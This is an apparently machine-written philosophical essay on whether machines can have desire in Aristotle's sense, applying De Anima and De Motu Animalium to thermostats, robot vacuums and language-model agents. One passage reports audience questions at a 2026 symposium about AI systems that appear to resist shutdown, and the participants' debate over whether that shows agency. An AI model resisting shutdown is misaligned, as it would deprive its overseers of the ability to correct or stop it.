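# Whether Machines Can Have Desire in Aristotle's Sense

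## The question and the ideas it rests on

Aristotle (384–322 BC) held that an animal moves itself because it desires something that appears good to it. An animal can notice a thing through perception and work out how to reach it through thought, but on his account neither moves the animal without desire. His general word for desire, *orexis*, covers hunger and anger as well as a reasoned wish for health. Engineers now routinely call their AI systems "agents", which raises the question of whether a machine could have desire in Aristotle's sense or can only serve purposes that people give it.

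A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple, familiar test case. A sensor registers dirt on the far side of a room, a controller turns the wheels, and the machine crosses the carpet and cleans the spot. Many people talk as if the machine wants things. Datteri (2026) uses such a robot to illustrate the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for treating a system as a rational thing with beliefs and desires. Someone who takes this stance credits the robot with a desire to reach the kitchen and a belief that its battery needs charging. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, describes some owners of the Roomba, a popular model, who see it as something like an agent, and others who see a plain machine. One owner hesitated to send "Spot" away for maintenance for fear of getting a different Roomba back. A writer for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ said that of course a Roomba cannot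 feel that something is dirty. These examples show how people think about the machine, but they leave open whether it wants anything.

If the manufacturer now fits better sensors, so that the machine can tell crumbs from the pattern in the carpet and smell spilled milk, it will make fewer mistakes about where the dirt is. But the upgrade has no bearing on whether a clean floor matters to it. Aristotle made a similar point about animals in the third book of *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), which the website Classics in the History of Psychology carries in J. A. Smith's translation. He observed that many animals perceive and yet stay in one place all their lives, so perception alone cannot produce movement from place to place.

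But Aristotle also held in *De Anima* that whatever perceives feels pleasure and pain, and that whatever feels pleasure and pain has desire. Someone who thinks the vacuum cleaner has desire could therefore reply that if it perceives dirt, it must also have desire. The dispute would then be about what counts as perceiving, since a sensor that changes its state when grit strikes it may be doing far less than an animal does when it tastes food. Aristotle's reasons for linking perception to desire depend on what he thought a soul was.

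### Soul as a set of capacities

Aristotle used "soul" (*psuchê*) to mean whatever makes a living thing alive. Plants therefore have souls, and the word does not imply a spirit inside the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he came to define the soul as the sum of a living body's basic vital functions. The three main functions are nutrition, perception, and intellect. Nutrition, which for Aristotle includes growth and reproduction, belongs to all living things. Perception distinguishes animals from plants, and even the simplest animal has the sense of touch. Among the living things of the natural world, only humans have intellect.

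Each capacity in the series depends on the ones before it. Aristotle compared the series to figures in geometry, where a square potentially contains a triangle. Plants feed without perceiving, but no animal perceives without also feeding. Desire enters the series together with perception, and Aristotle applied this rule even to certain insects cut in two. He noted that each half still perceives and moves, and he concluded that each half must also have desire.

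The vacuum cleaner fits this series badly. It seems to have something like the second capacity, detecting things, but shows no sign of the first, nutrition. Recharging looks a little like feeding, but for Aristotle food turns into the body of the animal that eats it, and electricity from a charger does not rebuild the machine. One could conclude that the machine does not really perceive, or that the order holds for animals but need not hold for everything. Aristotle left a little room for the second conclusion by limiting his claim that the other capacities need nutrition with the words "in mortal beings at least", though he surely did not have machines in mind.

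### Form, matter and ends

Aristotle explained how soul and body belong together using the ideas of matter and form, which he also applied to statues and houses. Matter is what a thing consists of, and form is the organization that makes it the kind of thing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000) gives the example of a statue of Hermes, whose matter is bronze and whose form is the Hermes shape. In the same way, the soul is the form of a living body. Aristotle thought it as pointless to ask whether soul and body are one as to ask whether wax and its shape are one.

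The comparison with the statue is flawed in one way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out. Bronze exists before a sculptor shapes it, but a human body doesn't exist before it has a soul, because being alive is what makes it a human body. The parts of a vacuum cleaner are like the bronze, since the motor and the plastic existed before assembly and will survive being taken apart.

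Aristotle wrote that if an axe were a natural body, what makes it an axe would be its soul, and an axe that lost this would be an axe in name only. As things are, it is just an axe, because to have a soul it would need to be a natural body with the power to start and stop its own movement. He then wrote that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and that an eye without sight is no more a real eye than the eye of a statue. Unlike an axe, a robot that leaves its dock every morning, goes round the furniture and halts does seem to start and stop itself. One can locate the real source of its movement in the designers and the owner who set the timer, or count the sensors and circuits inside it as source enough. Much of the later disagreement about machine desire goes back to this choice.

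Form and matter are two of the four factors that Aristotle looked for in a full explanation. The others are the agent that brings the thing about, such as the sculptor, and the purpose, such as honoring Hermes. He called the purpose "that for the sake of which", or the end. Living things have ends although nobody planned them. Roots take in food, for example, and leaves shelter the fruit. Fourie (2025) explains in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* that an end in this sense accounts for what a thing does without implying that the thing consciously aims at anything. So explaining something by its end does not by itself credit it with a desire. A vacuum cleaner also has an end, a clean floor, which its makers and users gave it.

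Aristotle distinguished two meanings of "for the sake of": the result an action is meant to achieve, and the being whose interest it serves. When a hungry dog looks for food, the intended result is a meal, and the dog itself benefits. When the vacuum cleaner crosses the room, the result is a clean floor, which benefits whoever lives there. Describing both simply as pursuing a goal makes this difference easy to miss.

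### Two uses of "agent"

Aristotle treats animals as agents in some places and says in others that only humans are agents. Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, avoids the contradiction by separating a broad sense of agency from a narrow one. An agent in the broad sense moves itself toward or away from things, and the source of the movement is within it. Animals are agents in this sense, and in his writings on animal motion Aristotle uses "acting" and "moving" more or less interchangeably. An agent in the narrow sense is an adult human who can reason about what to do.

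Both uses occur in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In Book III, Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice requires reasoning. In Book VI, he says that the lower animals have no share in action, even though they perceive.

This gives two tests for machines, a broad one and a much harder narrow one. A machine would pass the broad test by having something comparable to the appetite that sends a dog running to its bowl. To pass the narrow test, it would also need to have an end that it takes to be good and to deliberate about how to reach it. Current language models can write out competent deliberation but have never felt hunger, which is roughly the reverse of the order in which Aristotle thought these capacities come.

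### Three kinds of artificial system

The thermostat is the simplest system in these debates. It compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the general theory of agency, groups the thermostat with the hammer and the engine as things whose function a user or designer assigns.

A system trained by reinforcement learning learns its behavior by trial and error. It acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that behavior leading to a higher total reward becomes more likely. Engineers could train a vacuum cleaner this way by giving it one point for every gram of dirt it collects and taking away five for every collision. After enough practice runs, it would steer around chair legs even though nobody had written a rule telling it to. *Characterizing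 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that such systems have done remarkably well at games. The designers choose the rule that produces the reward. Once training stops, the system can keep behaving as it has learned to without receiving any reward.

The third kind is the language-model agent. A language model is a program trained on a huge quantity of text to predict how text continues. Developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when they connect it to tools such as a web browser and run it in a loop. A person types a task, such as "find a cheaper supplier and draft the order". The model writes the next step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Unlike the thermostat's setting, the task is in words, and the system can restate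 it, break it into parts and give reasons for each part.

### Goals, desires and consciousness

People often ask whether a machine "wants" something when they have one of three different questions in mind.

The least demanding question is whether a machine has goals. In a thin sense, a system has a goal if its behavior tends toward some result and corrects itself when something gets in the way. A thermostat meets that standard. Whether a machine has desires, in Aristotle's sense, depends on whether something appears good or pleasant to it and moves it for that reason. At a symposium on agency in May 2026, the philosopher Jeff Sebo described a minimal level of agency, which needs goal-directed behavior and some adaptive independence, and placed beliefs, desires and intentions at the next level up. Facal (2026) summarizes the symposium in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

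In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Sebo and colleagues use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, so a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. They reserve "sentience" for experiences that feel good or bad. We can at least imagine consciousness without desire, as in their example of a subject that passively experiences color but feels neither pleasure nor desire. It is harder to judge whether there could be desire with no experience at all. Aristotle did not pose the problem in these terms, but he did tie appetite to pleasure and pain. If pleasure and pain have to be felt, a machine without consciousness has no appetite, however well it pursues its goals.

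These questions are easily confused, as a discussion at the symposium showed. Audience members asked about advanced AI systems that appear to resist being shut down. Some participants took this as a possible sign of emerging agency, while others replied that behavior alone does not justify attributing real desires or intentions. The first group may well be right that such a system has a goal in the thin sense, and the second group could accept this without changing its position.

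Philosophers and researchers take several main views on desire itself. Some philosophers hold that an artifact can only serve ends that come from outside it. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people interact with AI, used Aristotle's contrast between nature and craft to argue that today's systems come close to this. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher of mind, holds that current language models have no desires of any kind and reproduce statistical patterns in text. Xabier Barandiaran ties agency to living, self-maintaining organization, so on his view outcomes can matter only to something that actively keeps itself going. Others believe that some machines already have a modest form of desire. The ethicist Dominic Martin's definition of agency leaves room for that view, because it requires only representations, motivational states such as preferences, and the ability to act on them. On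 Dennett's approach, a system has desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires. Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher, thinks that for many safety and governance purposes, we can work with observable traits such as long-term planning without considering consciousness.

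## What Aristotle means by desire

*Orexis*, Aristotle's general word for desire, comes from a Greek verb for reaching out. He used it for the state that moves an animal toward something or away from it. A horse has a desire when it trots to a trough and also when it shies from a snake. Aristotle wrote in *De Anima* that the same part of the soul desires some things and flees others, although what it is to desire differs from what it is to flee.

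### Appetite, spirit and wish

Aristotle divided desire into three kinds. One is appetite (*epithumia*), the desire for what is pleasant. Every animal has appetite, and hunger and thirst are its clearest examples.

Spirit (*thumos*) is the desire involved in anger, pride and self-assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its object as honor and social recognition. A man who wants to get even with a colleague for mocking him in a meeting has this kind of desire. Aristotle noted that one can define anger by its form, as a craving for revenge, or by its matter, as a boiling of the blood around the heart. He also thought that nearly all animals have spirit, so a dog that bristles at a rival presumably has it too.

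Wish (*boulēsis*) is rational desire for an end that a person takes to be good, such as health. It needs reason, so humans are the only animals that have it. Choice, which a person reaches by deliberating, combines desire with thought.

Aristotle placed wish in the part of the soul that reasons, and appetite and spirit in the part that does not. But he thought it absurd to divide desire this way, and argued that a single capacity, desire, accounts for movement in every case.

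Different kinds of desire can conflict in the same person. Suppose a surgeon has told a patient to drink nothing before an operation in the morning. The night is hot and there is a jug of water by the bed, so the patient has an appetite for the water as well as a wish to come through the operation safely. Aristotle thought that only beings with a sense of time can have such conflicts. Reasoning about tomorrow gives the patient grounds to hold back, but an immediate pleasure seems good without qualification to someone who is not thinking ahead.

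Aristotle argued that people who act on their reasoning are also acting on a wish, which is a desire. So if the patient leaves the jug alone, one desire, supported by reasoning, has prevailed over another, and reason has not beaten desire on its own. The patient may still give in to the appetite, since people often act against what they have worked out to be best.

### The unmoved mover and the moved mover

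Aristotle described how the soul moves the body as "a most difficult problem." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was difficult because he also believed that the soul does not move and that nothing strictly moves itself, since whatever causes a movement must be distinct from what it moves. Earlier philosophers had said that the soul is in motion and passes its motion on to the body, but Aristotle thought the soul was a set of capacities, which are not the kind of thing that can move.

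Alanen (2022), in *Aristotle on Action and Agency*, describes an example from Aristotle's *Physics* in which a man pushes a stone with a stick. The stick moves the stone only because the man's hand moves the stick, and the man moves his hand. Such a series cannot go back forever, so Aristotle concluded that it must begin with something that causes movement without moving.

In *De Anima* III.10, Aristotle applies this pattern to animals. The object of desire, a good that the animal can get by acting, causes movement without itself moving. The object sets desire going, and desire sets the body going, so scholars call desire a "moved mover". The animal then goes from one place to another. In the hospital, the water is the object, the thirst is the moved mover, and the patient who leans over and takes the jug is what moves.

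Only a good that seems achievable can move a person to act. Someone may wish never to die, but that wish alone does not lead them to act.

### Perception, imagination and thought

In *On the Motion of Animals* (*De Motu Animalium*), Aristotle listed the things that move an animal as thought, imagination, choice, wish and appetite, then reduced them to two, thought and desire. Perception and imagination can take the place of thought because all three tell things apart. For example, a jug of water has no effect on a patient who does not know it is there, but the patient can be led to drink by seeing the jug, picturing it after the lights go out, or working out that there must be a tap down the corridor.

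Imagination (*phantasia*) is the capacity by which something appears to an animal that is not perceiving it. According to Corcilius and Gregoric's *Aristotle's Model of Animal Motion* (2013), Aristotle thought that perceiving a thing changes the body, and that some of the change remains after the thing has gone, as happens with after-images and dreams. These traces can affect the animal much as the thing itself did, which is why people shudder at a mere idea. A hungry dog can therefore go to a butcher's shop it cannot see, because it remembers getting food there. Imagination also lets an animal go after something that does not exist.

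Aristotle held that an animal cannot have desire without imagination, and also that everything that perceives has desire. These claims can both be true only if every animal has imagination, and scholars disagree about whether he thought so. Corcilius and Gregoric find that he attributed at least a rudimentary form of imagination to every animal that can move from place to place. Humans have a further form that works with calculation.

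### The "drink" example

In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle asked why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He compared action to a proof, in which someone who puts the two premises together sees the conclusion at once. Action also has two premises, one about what is good and one about what is possible, and its conclusion is the act itself. In one of Aristotle's examples, appetite says, "I have to drink," perception, imagination or thought says, "Here's drink," and the animal drinks at once.

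The talking is a figure of speech, since a dog can do this without any sentences in its head. A thirsty dog is already prepared to go for water. Seeing a puddle turns its general thirst into an active desire for this water, and the dog drinks without a further step of deciding to. Aristotle wrote that the activity of desire takes the place of questioning or thinking.

Both premises are necessary. If the dog isn't thirsty, it sees the puddle and walks past. If it is thirsty but there is no water nearby, it has nothing to drink, though it may remember a pond and head for it. Aristotle added that the act follows only if nothing prevents it, so a dog on a short leash may stay thirsty even though it can see the puddle.

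Philosophers call this pattern the "practical syllogism", a name Aristotle did not use, and have usually taken it as a picture of deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead reads it as an account of what triggers movement in any animal, with humans as the clearest example. This reading fits the thirsty dog, which has nothing to deliberate about, but it fits less easily with another example in the same chapter. Someone who needs a covering reasons that a coat is a covering, that he must make a coat, and that he has to begin with the first step. According to the encyclopedia, reasoning only changes how he finds out what to do now, and the last link between desire and action is the same as in the dog.

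One could describe a thermostat in the same way. The room should be at 20 degrees, it is at 18, and the heating comes on at once. So the pattern alone does not show that something has a desire. If the dog has one and the thermostat does not, the difference must be in what happens inside them.

### From warmth around the heart to moving legs

Aristotle thought that when an animal perceives or imagines something pleasant or painful, part of its body grows warmer or colder, especially around the heart. His evidence included fear, confidence, sexual excitement, blushing, turning pale and shivering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this warming or cooling is the material side of a desire. A desire also involves the perception that sets it off.

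Aristotle believed that the warmth is turned into movement by the *pneuma*, a kind of air that every animal has in it from birth. The pneuma expands as it warms and contracts as it cools, pushing and pulling on the sinews, which move the bones. The flesh around the joints also softens or hardens, which gives each limb something firm to move against. A tiny change near the heart can have large effects, just as a slight turn of the rudder swings the bow of a ship a long way.

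The soul does not have to supervise all this. Aristotle compared an animal to a city with good laws, where the citizens do their work out of habit and don't need a king standing over each of them.

Aristotle was wrong about most of the physiology. Nerves and muscles do what he assigned to pneuma and sinews, and the brain does much of what he assigned to the heart. But Corcilius and Gregoric point out that his general plan, in which changes travel from the senses to a center and from there to the limbs, resembles that of modern neuroscience. One can therefore accept his order of events without accepting his claims about pneuma.

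In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle also compared animals with machines, using the automatic puppets of his day. One small movement in a puppet released a set of cables and made wooden pegs knock against each other. He likened an animal's sinews to the cables and its bones to the pegs. But he noted that parts of an animal swell with warmth and shrink with cold, while the parts of a puppet stay as they are.

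That difference would not exclude an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends as it warms and works a switch. Corcilius and Gregoric think the important difference is instead that the warming in an animal begins with a perception, which is an awareness of something. They point out that Aristotle knew boiling water could also turn heat into a push. They admit that he did not explain how a change in the body becomes a perception. He assumed that animals have the kind of soul that makes this happen. He therefore offers little help with the hardest part of building a machine with desires.

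### How pleasure and pain connect perception to desire

Animals perceive many things that they don't desire. A rabbit in a field sees stones, fence posts and clouds without pursuing or avoiding them. For Aristotle, perceiving becomes desiring when the thing perceived is pleasant or painful. In *De Anima* III.7, he compares plain perceiving to simply saying something, and pursuing a pleasant thing or fleeing a painful one to affirming or denying.

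Whether an animal finds something pleasant depends on the animal's condition. Corcilius and Gregoric give the example of a hungry rabbit that finds the sight of a carrot pleasant, so it goes over and eats. After a great many carrots, the same sight gives it no pleasure and may even be unpleasant, so it stops. Corcilius and Gregoric conclude that animals are built to enjoy what keeps their bodies in their natural condition and to dislike what disturbs it. In modern terms, they call this a "homeostatic regulation mechanism", which would also describe a thermostat.

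On this interpretation, an animal has an appetite whenever it perceives something with pleasure, but pleasure does not have to be its goal. For example, a rabbit can be after a carrot without being after the pleasure.

Scholars disagree about how much the rabbit must grasp to desire the carrot. Martha Nussbaum and David Furley held that an animal has to see a thing as desirable, and Nussbaum thought that imagination makes this possible. Corcilius and Gregoric think that in simple cases the rabbit only needs to be aware of the carrot, because the state of its body determines whether that awareness is pleasant. Bermúdez holds that perceiving something as good just means that it appears worth pursuing, which doesn't require intellect.

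This disagreement affects what a machine would need in order to have desire, though better sensors would not supply any of it on either view. If Nussbaum and Furley are right, objects would have to be able to appear desirable to the machine. If Corcilius and Gregoric are right, the machine would need genuine perception and a body with a natural condition to preserve.

### Whether the movement starts outside the animal

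Bermúdez raises a problem for the idea that animals are agents. A self-mover has the source of its movement within it. But if a puddle sets off a dog's thirst, and the thirst makes the dog walk, the movement seems to start with the puddle, which is outside the dog.

Bermúdez argues that an object moves an animal as something pleasant or painful, not just by being there, and that which of the two it is depends on the animal. Aristotle remarked, for example, that the smell of food is pleasant to the hungry but not to those who have eaten enough. Bermúdez therefore places the source of the movement in the animal's own nature, which largely determines what it finds pleasant. Alanen similarly argues that the object of desire moves an animal only as something good for that animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and says that the unmoved mover is strictly the animal's awareness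 of the object.

Aristotle's wording is somewhat ambiguous. He wrote that the unmoved mover is the good that action can achieve, which sounds more like the water than an awareness of the water. But he also wrote that the object moves the animal by being thought of or imagined, which supports the answer that Bermúdez and the others give. Their answer is also plausible in itself, since a dog isn't drawn to a puddle it never notices.

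Corcilius and Gregoric add that a self-mover need not start a chain of causes from nothing. A rabbit hops toward a carrot when light from it reaches the rabbit, much as a sunflower turns when light reaches it. They accept that a very simple animal may be as predictable as the sunflower. Aristotle would still call the animal a self-mover, because it moves through being aware of something.

Awareness without desire is not enough, however. A frightening thought can make a person's heart pound whether or not they want it to. Aristotle counted this as an involuntary movement of one part of the body. Corcilius and Gregoric interpret such a movement as passing through the animal but not originating in it.

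A thermostat is like the dog in that its response depends on its own state, since cool air makes it switch on the heating only if the dial is high enough. But somebody turned the dial, while the dog likes water by nature. There is also no sign that the thermostat finds cool air unpleasant. Because it lacks pleasure, pain and a nature of its own, Bermúdez's answer gives little support to the claim that it has desires.

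### Needs, stored targets and dispositions

People can easily mistake a desire for a bodily need, a stored target or a disposition to act. A thermostat has some of these three more clearly than others.

A body needs whatever it must have to stay alive and healthy, but it may not desire those things. A wilting plant needs water, but on Aristotle's account it does not desire any, because plants feed without perceiving. He once wrote that all living things reach out for a share in the eternal, which they get by reproducing, and he used the verb from which *orexis* comes. He was presumably speaking loosely, since otherwise plants would have desires. Animals' needs and desires can also differ. Someone who is short of iron may not crave food that contains it, and a glutton goes on eating when full. A thermostat needs electric power in the sense that it stops working without it, but it does nothing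 to get power, and the warmth it brings about is for the people in the room.

A stored target is a record of how things should be, which a system can compare with how they are. A thermostat has one in the position of its dial or a number in its memory. But such a record can exist without a desire. A hotel receptionist can write down that a guest wants a call at five without caring whether the guest gets up. Aristotle observed that the mind can think of something frightening without urging us to fear it.

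Corcilius and Gregoric also doubt that the simplest appetites involve a target of this kind. They argue that the state of the rabbit's body explains both why it starts eating and why it stops. If the rabbit instead imagined itself eating a carrot and tried to make this happen, they object, that would not explain why it stops when it does. One could call the body's natural condition a target too, but on their account the rabbit does not have to represent that condition.

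Many modern philosophers define desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A patient who wants water, for example, will tend to reach for the jug if she believes it is full and to ring for the nurse if she believes it is empty. This definition fits a wider theory that beliefs and desires together cause actions. Alanen reports that Donald Davidson, one of the best-known defenders of that theory, thought Aristotle had more or less invented the subject, but does not find this a particularly good interpretation of Aristotle.

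The "drink" example lends Davidson some support, because it pairs something like a desire with something like a belief. But for Aristotle, an active desire is a change going on in the animal, while a disposition can be inactive, as in a sleeping patient who may still be disposed to drink on waking. The modern definition also requires beliefs about what will cause what, whereas Aristotle's dog only has to see the puddle.

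The largest difference is that the modern definition leaves out pleasure and goodness. A man might touch every lamppost he passes, although he does not enjoy it and sees no point in it. By the modern definition he wants to touch them, because he is disposed to do so. On Aristotle's account he desires to touch them only if doing so appears pleasant or good to him in some way. A defender of the modern definition could accept that the man has a strange desire and add that people also want to do dull things, such as paying a bill on time. Aristotle can explain the bill as well, because someone who does not enjoy paying it may still think it good to pay and so wish to do it.

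A thermostat is disposed to switch on the heating when the room is cold. Whether it meets the modern definition of desire depends on whether its reading of 18 degrees counts as a belief. If the reading is a belief, it is hard to deny that the thermostat wants the room to be warmer. But the thermostat does very little with the reading, which is a reason to doubt that it is a belief. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps the same switch closed and tries nothing else. A language-model agent looking for a cheaper supplier can try a second website when the first fails to load, so it comes much closer to doing whatever it takes. It might even fully meet the modern definition without feeling pleasure or pain, but then it would have no appetite in Aristotle's sense.

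## Why desire matters more than perception for agency

Aristotle argued for putting desire first in *De Anima* III.9 and III.10. He went through the capacities of the soul and asked whether each could be what moves an animal from place to place. He set aside growth, which belongs to nutrition, and left breathing and sleep for another occasion (translation on Classics in the History of Psychology). He was interested only in travel that an animal starts itself. Coren (2019), in *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, gives the example of a duck that holds its place against a creek's current while a rag in the same water drifts downhill.

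### The argument by elimination

Nutrition is the easiest capacity to rule out as the source of travel. Unless forced to move, an animal always travels to reach or avoid something, and nutrition involves no such aim. Plants also have nutrition, and Aristotle argued that if it were the source of travel, they would travel too and have the organs for it.

Perception does not explain why animals move from place to place, because many animals perceive yet never leave the spot where they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Aristotle had sponges and oysters in mind, and Coren adds sea squirts and a kind of sea anemone. Aristotle thought that if perceiving gave an animal the power to travel, these animals would have the organs they needed, since nature makes nothing without a purpose and never leaves out what is necessary. He allowed for deformed and undeveloped creatures,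 but pointed out that stationary animals reproduce, mature and decline as they should. His argument answers the possible objection that an oyster's perception would make it move if it had legs.

Aristotle gave four reasons for ruling out intellect as the source of action. Purely theoretical thinking, as in geometry, has nothing to do with what to pursue or avoid. Even the thought of something frightening or pleasant does not immediately prompt anyone to act. Even when people think they should act, some follow their appetite instead. And someone who knows medicine is not necessarily treating anybody, so using knowledge requires something besides the knowledge itself. Coren illustrates the second reason with a claustrophobic woman stuck in an elevator. With reason alone, she would calmly consider her options, but desire makes her want to bang on the doors.

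Aristotle also doubted that desire, the obvious remaining candidate, fully accounts for movement. Self-controlled people have an appetite for something and still refuse it, because they follow their intellect. III.9 ends without settling what causes movement.

III.10 begins by returning to two of the rejected candidates, desire and intellect. Aristotle wrote that both appear to be sources of movement, as long as imagination counts as a kind of thinking, which allows the account to cover animals that cannot reason. By intellect he now meant practical thought. Desire provides an end, practical thought reasons back from it to something the person can do now, and the last step of the thinking is the first step of the action. In the coat example, the man reasons from his need for a covering back to the first step in making one.

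Aristotle then reduced the two sources of movement, desire and thought, to desire alone. He argued that if both produce movement, they must do so through something they have in common. Thought never produces movement without desire, because a person who acts on reasoning is also acting on a wish. But desire can produce movement against reasoning, as it does when someone gives in to an appetite.

Aristotle seems to reject desire at the end of one chapter and accept it at the start of the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some have called his treatment confused, but suggests instead that his doubts may have concerned only one kind of desire taken by itself. This fits his example well, since the self-controlled person resists an appetite by acting on a wish.

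Coren relies instead on Aristotle's wording. Aristotle denied that nutrition and perception are "the mover", but he denied only that desire is "in charge" of the movement, and a thing can move something without being in charge of it. Coren finds the same weaker wording in the passage on intellect, though the contrast is less clear there because, in Smith's translation, Aristotle also denies that intellect is "the cause of such movement". Coren also notes that only humans exercise this kind of self-control, so the example does not count against desire in dogs or ducks.

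On Coren's reading, desire is the main mover but never works without imagination or practical thought. He compares desire to a bus driver, who moves the passengers. The driver also needs tires and a road with some grip, but nobody would call the road's grip a mover. The comparison makes Aristotle's conclusion consistent, but it does not show that desire is like the driver and perception like the road.

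### Do oysters count against desire too?

Aristotle argues that perception is not the source of travel because some animals perceive but stay in one place. But he also holds that whatever perceives has appetite, so a stationary animal such as an oyster has appetite too. If staying put counts against perception as the source of travel, it should count equally against desire.

Aristotle could say that the oyster's appetite would move it if it had the organs for movement. But he rejects the same argument when it is made for perception, on the ground that nature leaves out nothing necessary. He would need a reason to accept the argument for appetite but not for perception, and he gives none in III.9.

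A better reply is that some stationary animals do move a little. Campeggiani (2020), in *Aristotle on Perceptual Interests*, quotes a report in Aristotle's *History of Animals* that a sponge contracts when it becomes aware that someone means to pull it off, and also in rough seas. The sponge seems to be avoiding something while staying in place. In *De Anima* III.11, Aristotle wrote that animals with no sense except touch clearly feel pleasure and pain, so they must have desire. Since their movements are indefinite, he suggested that they have desire and imagination "indefinitely" too. Coren takes him to mean animals such as sea urchins and anemones, and contrasts them with the duck, which flies off to one particular spot.

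Desire and movement would then vary together, with vague desires producing vague movements and definite desires taking an animal to definite places. But perception also varies with movement. Aristotle pointed out in III.12 that animals that travel need senses that work at a distance, or they would die for lack of food. A sea urchin that can only feel what touches it cannot head towards distant food, however hungry it is. So its limited movements could be due to its limited senses as much as to its indefinite desires.

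The premise about stationary animals therefore shows only that perception is not enough for travel, and neither is desire. The fact that desire is present whenever an animal moves itself doesn't set it apart, because Aristotle held that desire requires imagination, so imagination must be present every time too.

Aristotle argued against nutrition from the premise that an animal always travels toward something or away from it, and that premise does favor desire. Suppose two dogs smell the same piece of liver. One is hungry and runs to it. The other was once sick after eating liver and backs away. Smell gives both dogs the same information about what is there and where it is, so this information cannot explain why they go in opposite directions. A better sense of smell would only help them find the liver sooner or avoid it from farther off. The difference comes from what attracts one dog and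 repels the other, which is what Aristotle meant by desire.

### Without appetite, no perception

Aristotle could not accept the common description of robots as already able to see and hear and lacking only desire. The example of the dogs likewise treats perceiving and desiring as separate, so that a machine might have one without the other.

In book II, chapter 3 of *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), Aristotle argued that whatever has a sense can feel pleasure and pain, and therefore has appetite. It follows that anything without appetite does not perceive, so if the robot vacuum cleaner has no appetite, it lacks perception as well as desire.

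The weakest step is from having a sense to feeling pleasure and pain. Aristotle supported it by describing what the senses do for an animal. He wrote that touch is the sense for food because food is dry or moist and hot or cold, and animals detect these qualities by touch. Hunger is a desire for the dry and hot, and thirst a desire for the cold and moist. Touch is also how an animal meets the things that can kill it. Too much light or noise damages only the eye or ear, but too much heat destroys the whole animal. An animal that could not take some things and avoid others on contact would not survive.

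This reasoning works fairly well for animals, since a creature that has to eat and can be burned has good reason to find some contacts pleasant and others painful. It works less well for a camera that sorts bolts in a factory, because the camera does not eat and nothing about a bolt is good or bad for it. Aristotle would presumably say that the camera does not see the bolts at all. But his argument depends on the perceiver being alive, which someone who thinks machines can see will not accept.

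Campeggiani argues that the link is even closer, because Aristotle treats pleasure and pain as part of perceiving and not as a later reaction. Her main example is smell. Aristotle thought that humans have a poor sense of smell and cannot smell anything without finding it pleasant or painful. He compared this with the vision of hard-eyed animals, which he thought probably tell colors apart only by whether something frightens them. On this reading, the two dogs do not quite smell the same thing, because the liver smells good to one and bad to the other. The information they share is only part of what each perceives.

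The ancient commentator Simplicius objected that people taste some things with indifference. Aristotle himself wrote at the start of the *Metaphysics* that we value our senses, above all sight, even when we don't intend to do anything. Campeggiani replies that seeing still helps us build up memory and experience, and that pleasure and pain are less noticeable in the more precise senses. This may be true, but most people feel nothing when they look at a gray wall, and they still see it. The argument in II.3 requires only that a perceiver be capable of feeling pleasure and pain, not that every perception be pleasant or painful.

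A more serious objection comes from Long, Sebo and colleagues, who imagined a subject that experiences color but feels neither pleasure nor desire. If such a subject is possible, Aristotle's rule that perception requires appetite is true of animals but not of every possible perceiver. It is hard to say whether such a subject is possible. Aristotle drew his evidence from creatures that feed themselves, and he gave no separate argument for anything else.

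### Detecting and perceiving

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain why someone might deny that a robot perceives, even though it plainly responds to what is around it. If someone leaves garlic beside tofu in the refrigerator, the tofu will start to smell of garlic, but nobody would conclude that the tofu smells the garlic the way a person opening the door does. The garlic is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the garlic affects.

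Aristotle discussed similar cases, such as air that takes on a smell without smelling anything and plants that grow warmer or colder without feeling it. He described a sense as a power to receive the form of a thing without its matter, as wax takes the imprint of a ring without its gold. The encyclopedia turns this into three conditions for perception. The perceiver must have the right capacity for receiving the object's form, the object must act on that capacity, and the capacity must come to match the form as a result.

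The tofu fails the first condition, but the encyclopedia acknowledges that this condition does not specify what having the right capacity involves. Aristotle did not fully explain it either. He wrote that smelling involves observing the result of being affected by a smell, as well as being affected by it. He also wrote that plants cannot perceive because they lack a "mean", a midpoint between opposite qualities. For example, we notice water that is warmer or colder than our hand, but hardly notice water at the same temperature.

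Many instruments do better than tofu on these tests. A gas alarm has a baseline, which is a kind of midpoint, and it responds when the air departs from it. The change in its sensor also makes something further happen, whereas tofu only takes on the smell of garlic. We can say that a thing "detects" garlic if it changes in a regular way when garlic is near and the change then guides what the thing does. Perceiving garlic also requires being aware of it, and on Aristotle's account, an animal that perceives garlic is the sort of being that could like or dislike the smell.

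Campeggiani explains that scholars disagree about the physical side of perceiving. Richard Sorabji held that the sense organ literally takes on the quality it perceives. If so, a sensor and a nose might have something in common, although Sorabji thought this physical change was only the material side of perception. Myles Burnyeat held that perceiving is purely mental and involves no physical change, in which case a sensor does nothing that is even part of perceiving. On either view, making a sensor more accurate would not make it perceive.

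It is hard to tell directly whether a machine is aware of garlic, but the link between perception and appetite gives another way to approach the question. Aristotle thought that any perceiver must find some things pleasant or painful, so one can also ask whether this is true of the machine. Behavior alone may not give the answer. An engineer could program a robot to back away from garlic, which would show that it detects garlic but not that it minds the smell. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related complaint about cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems.

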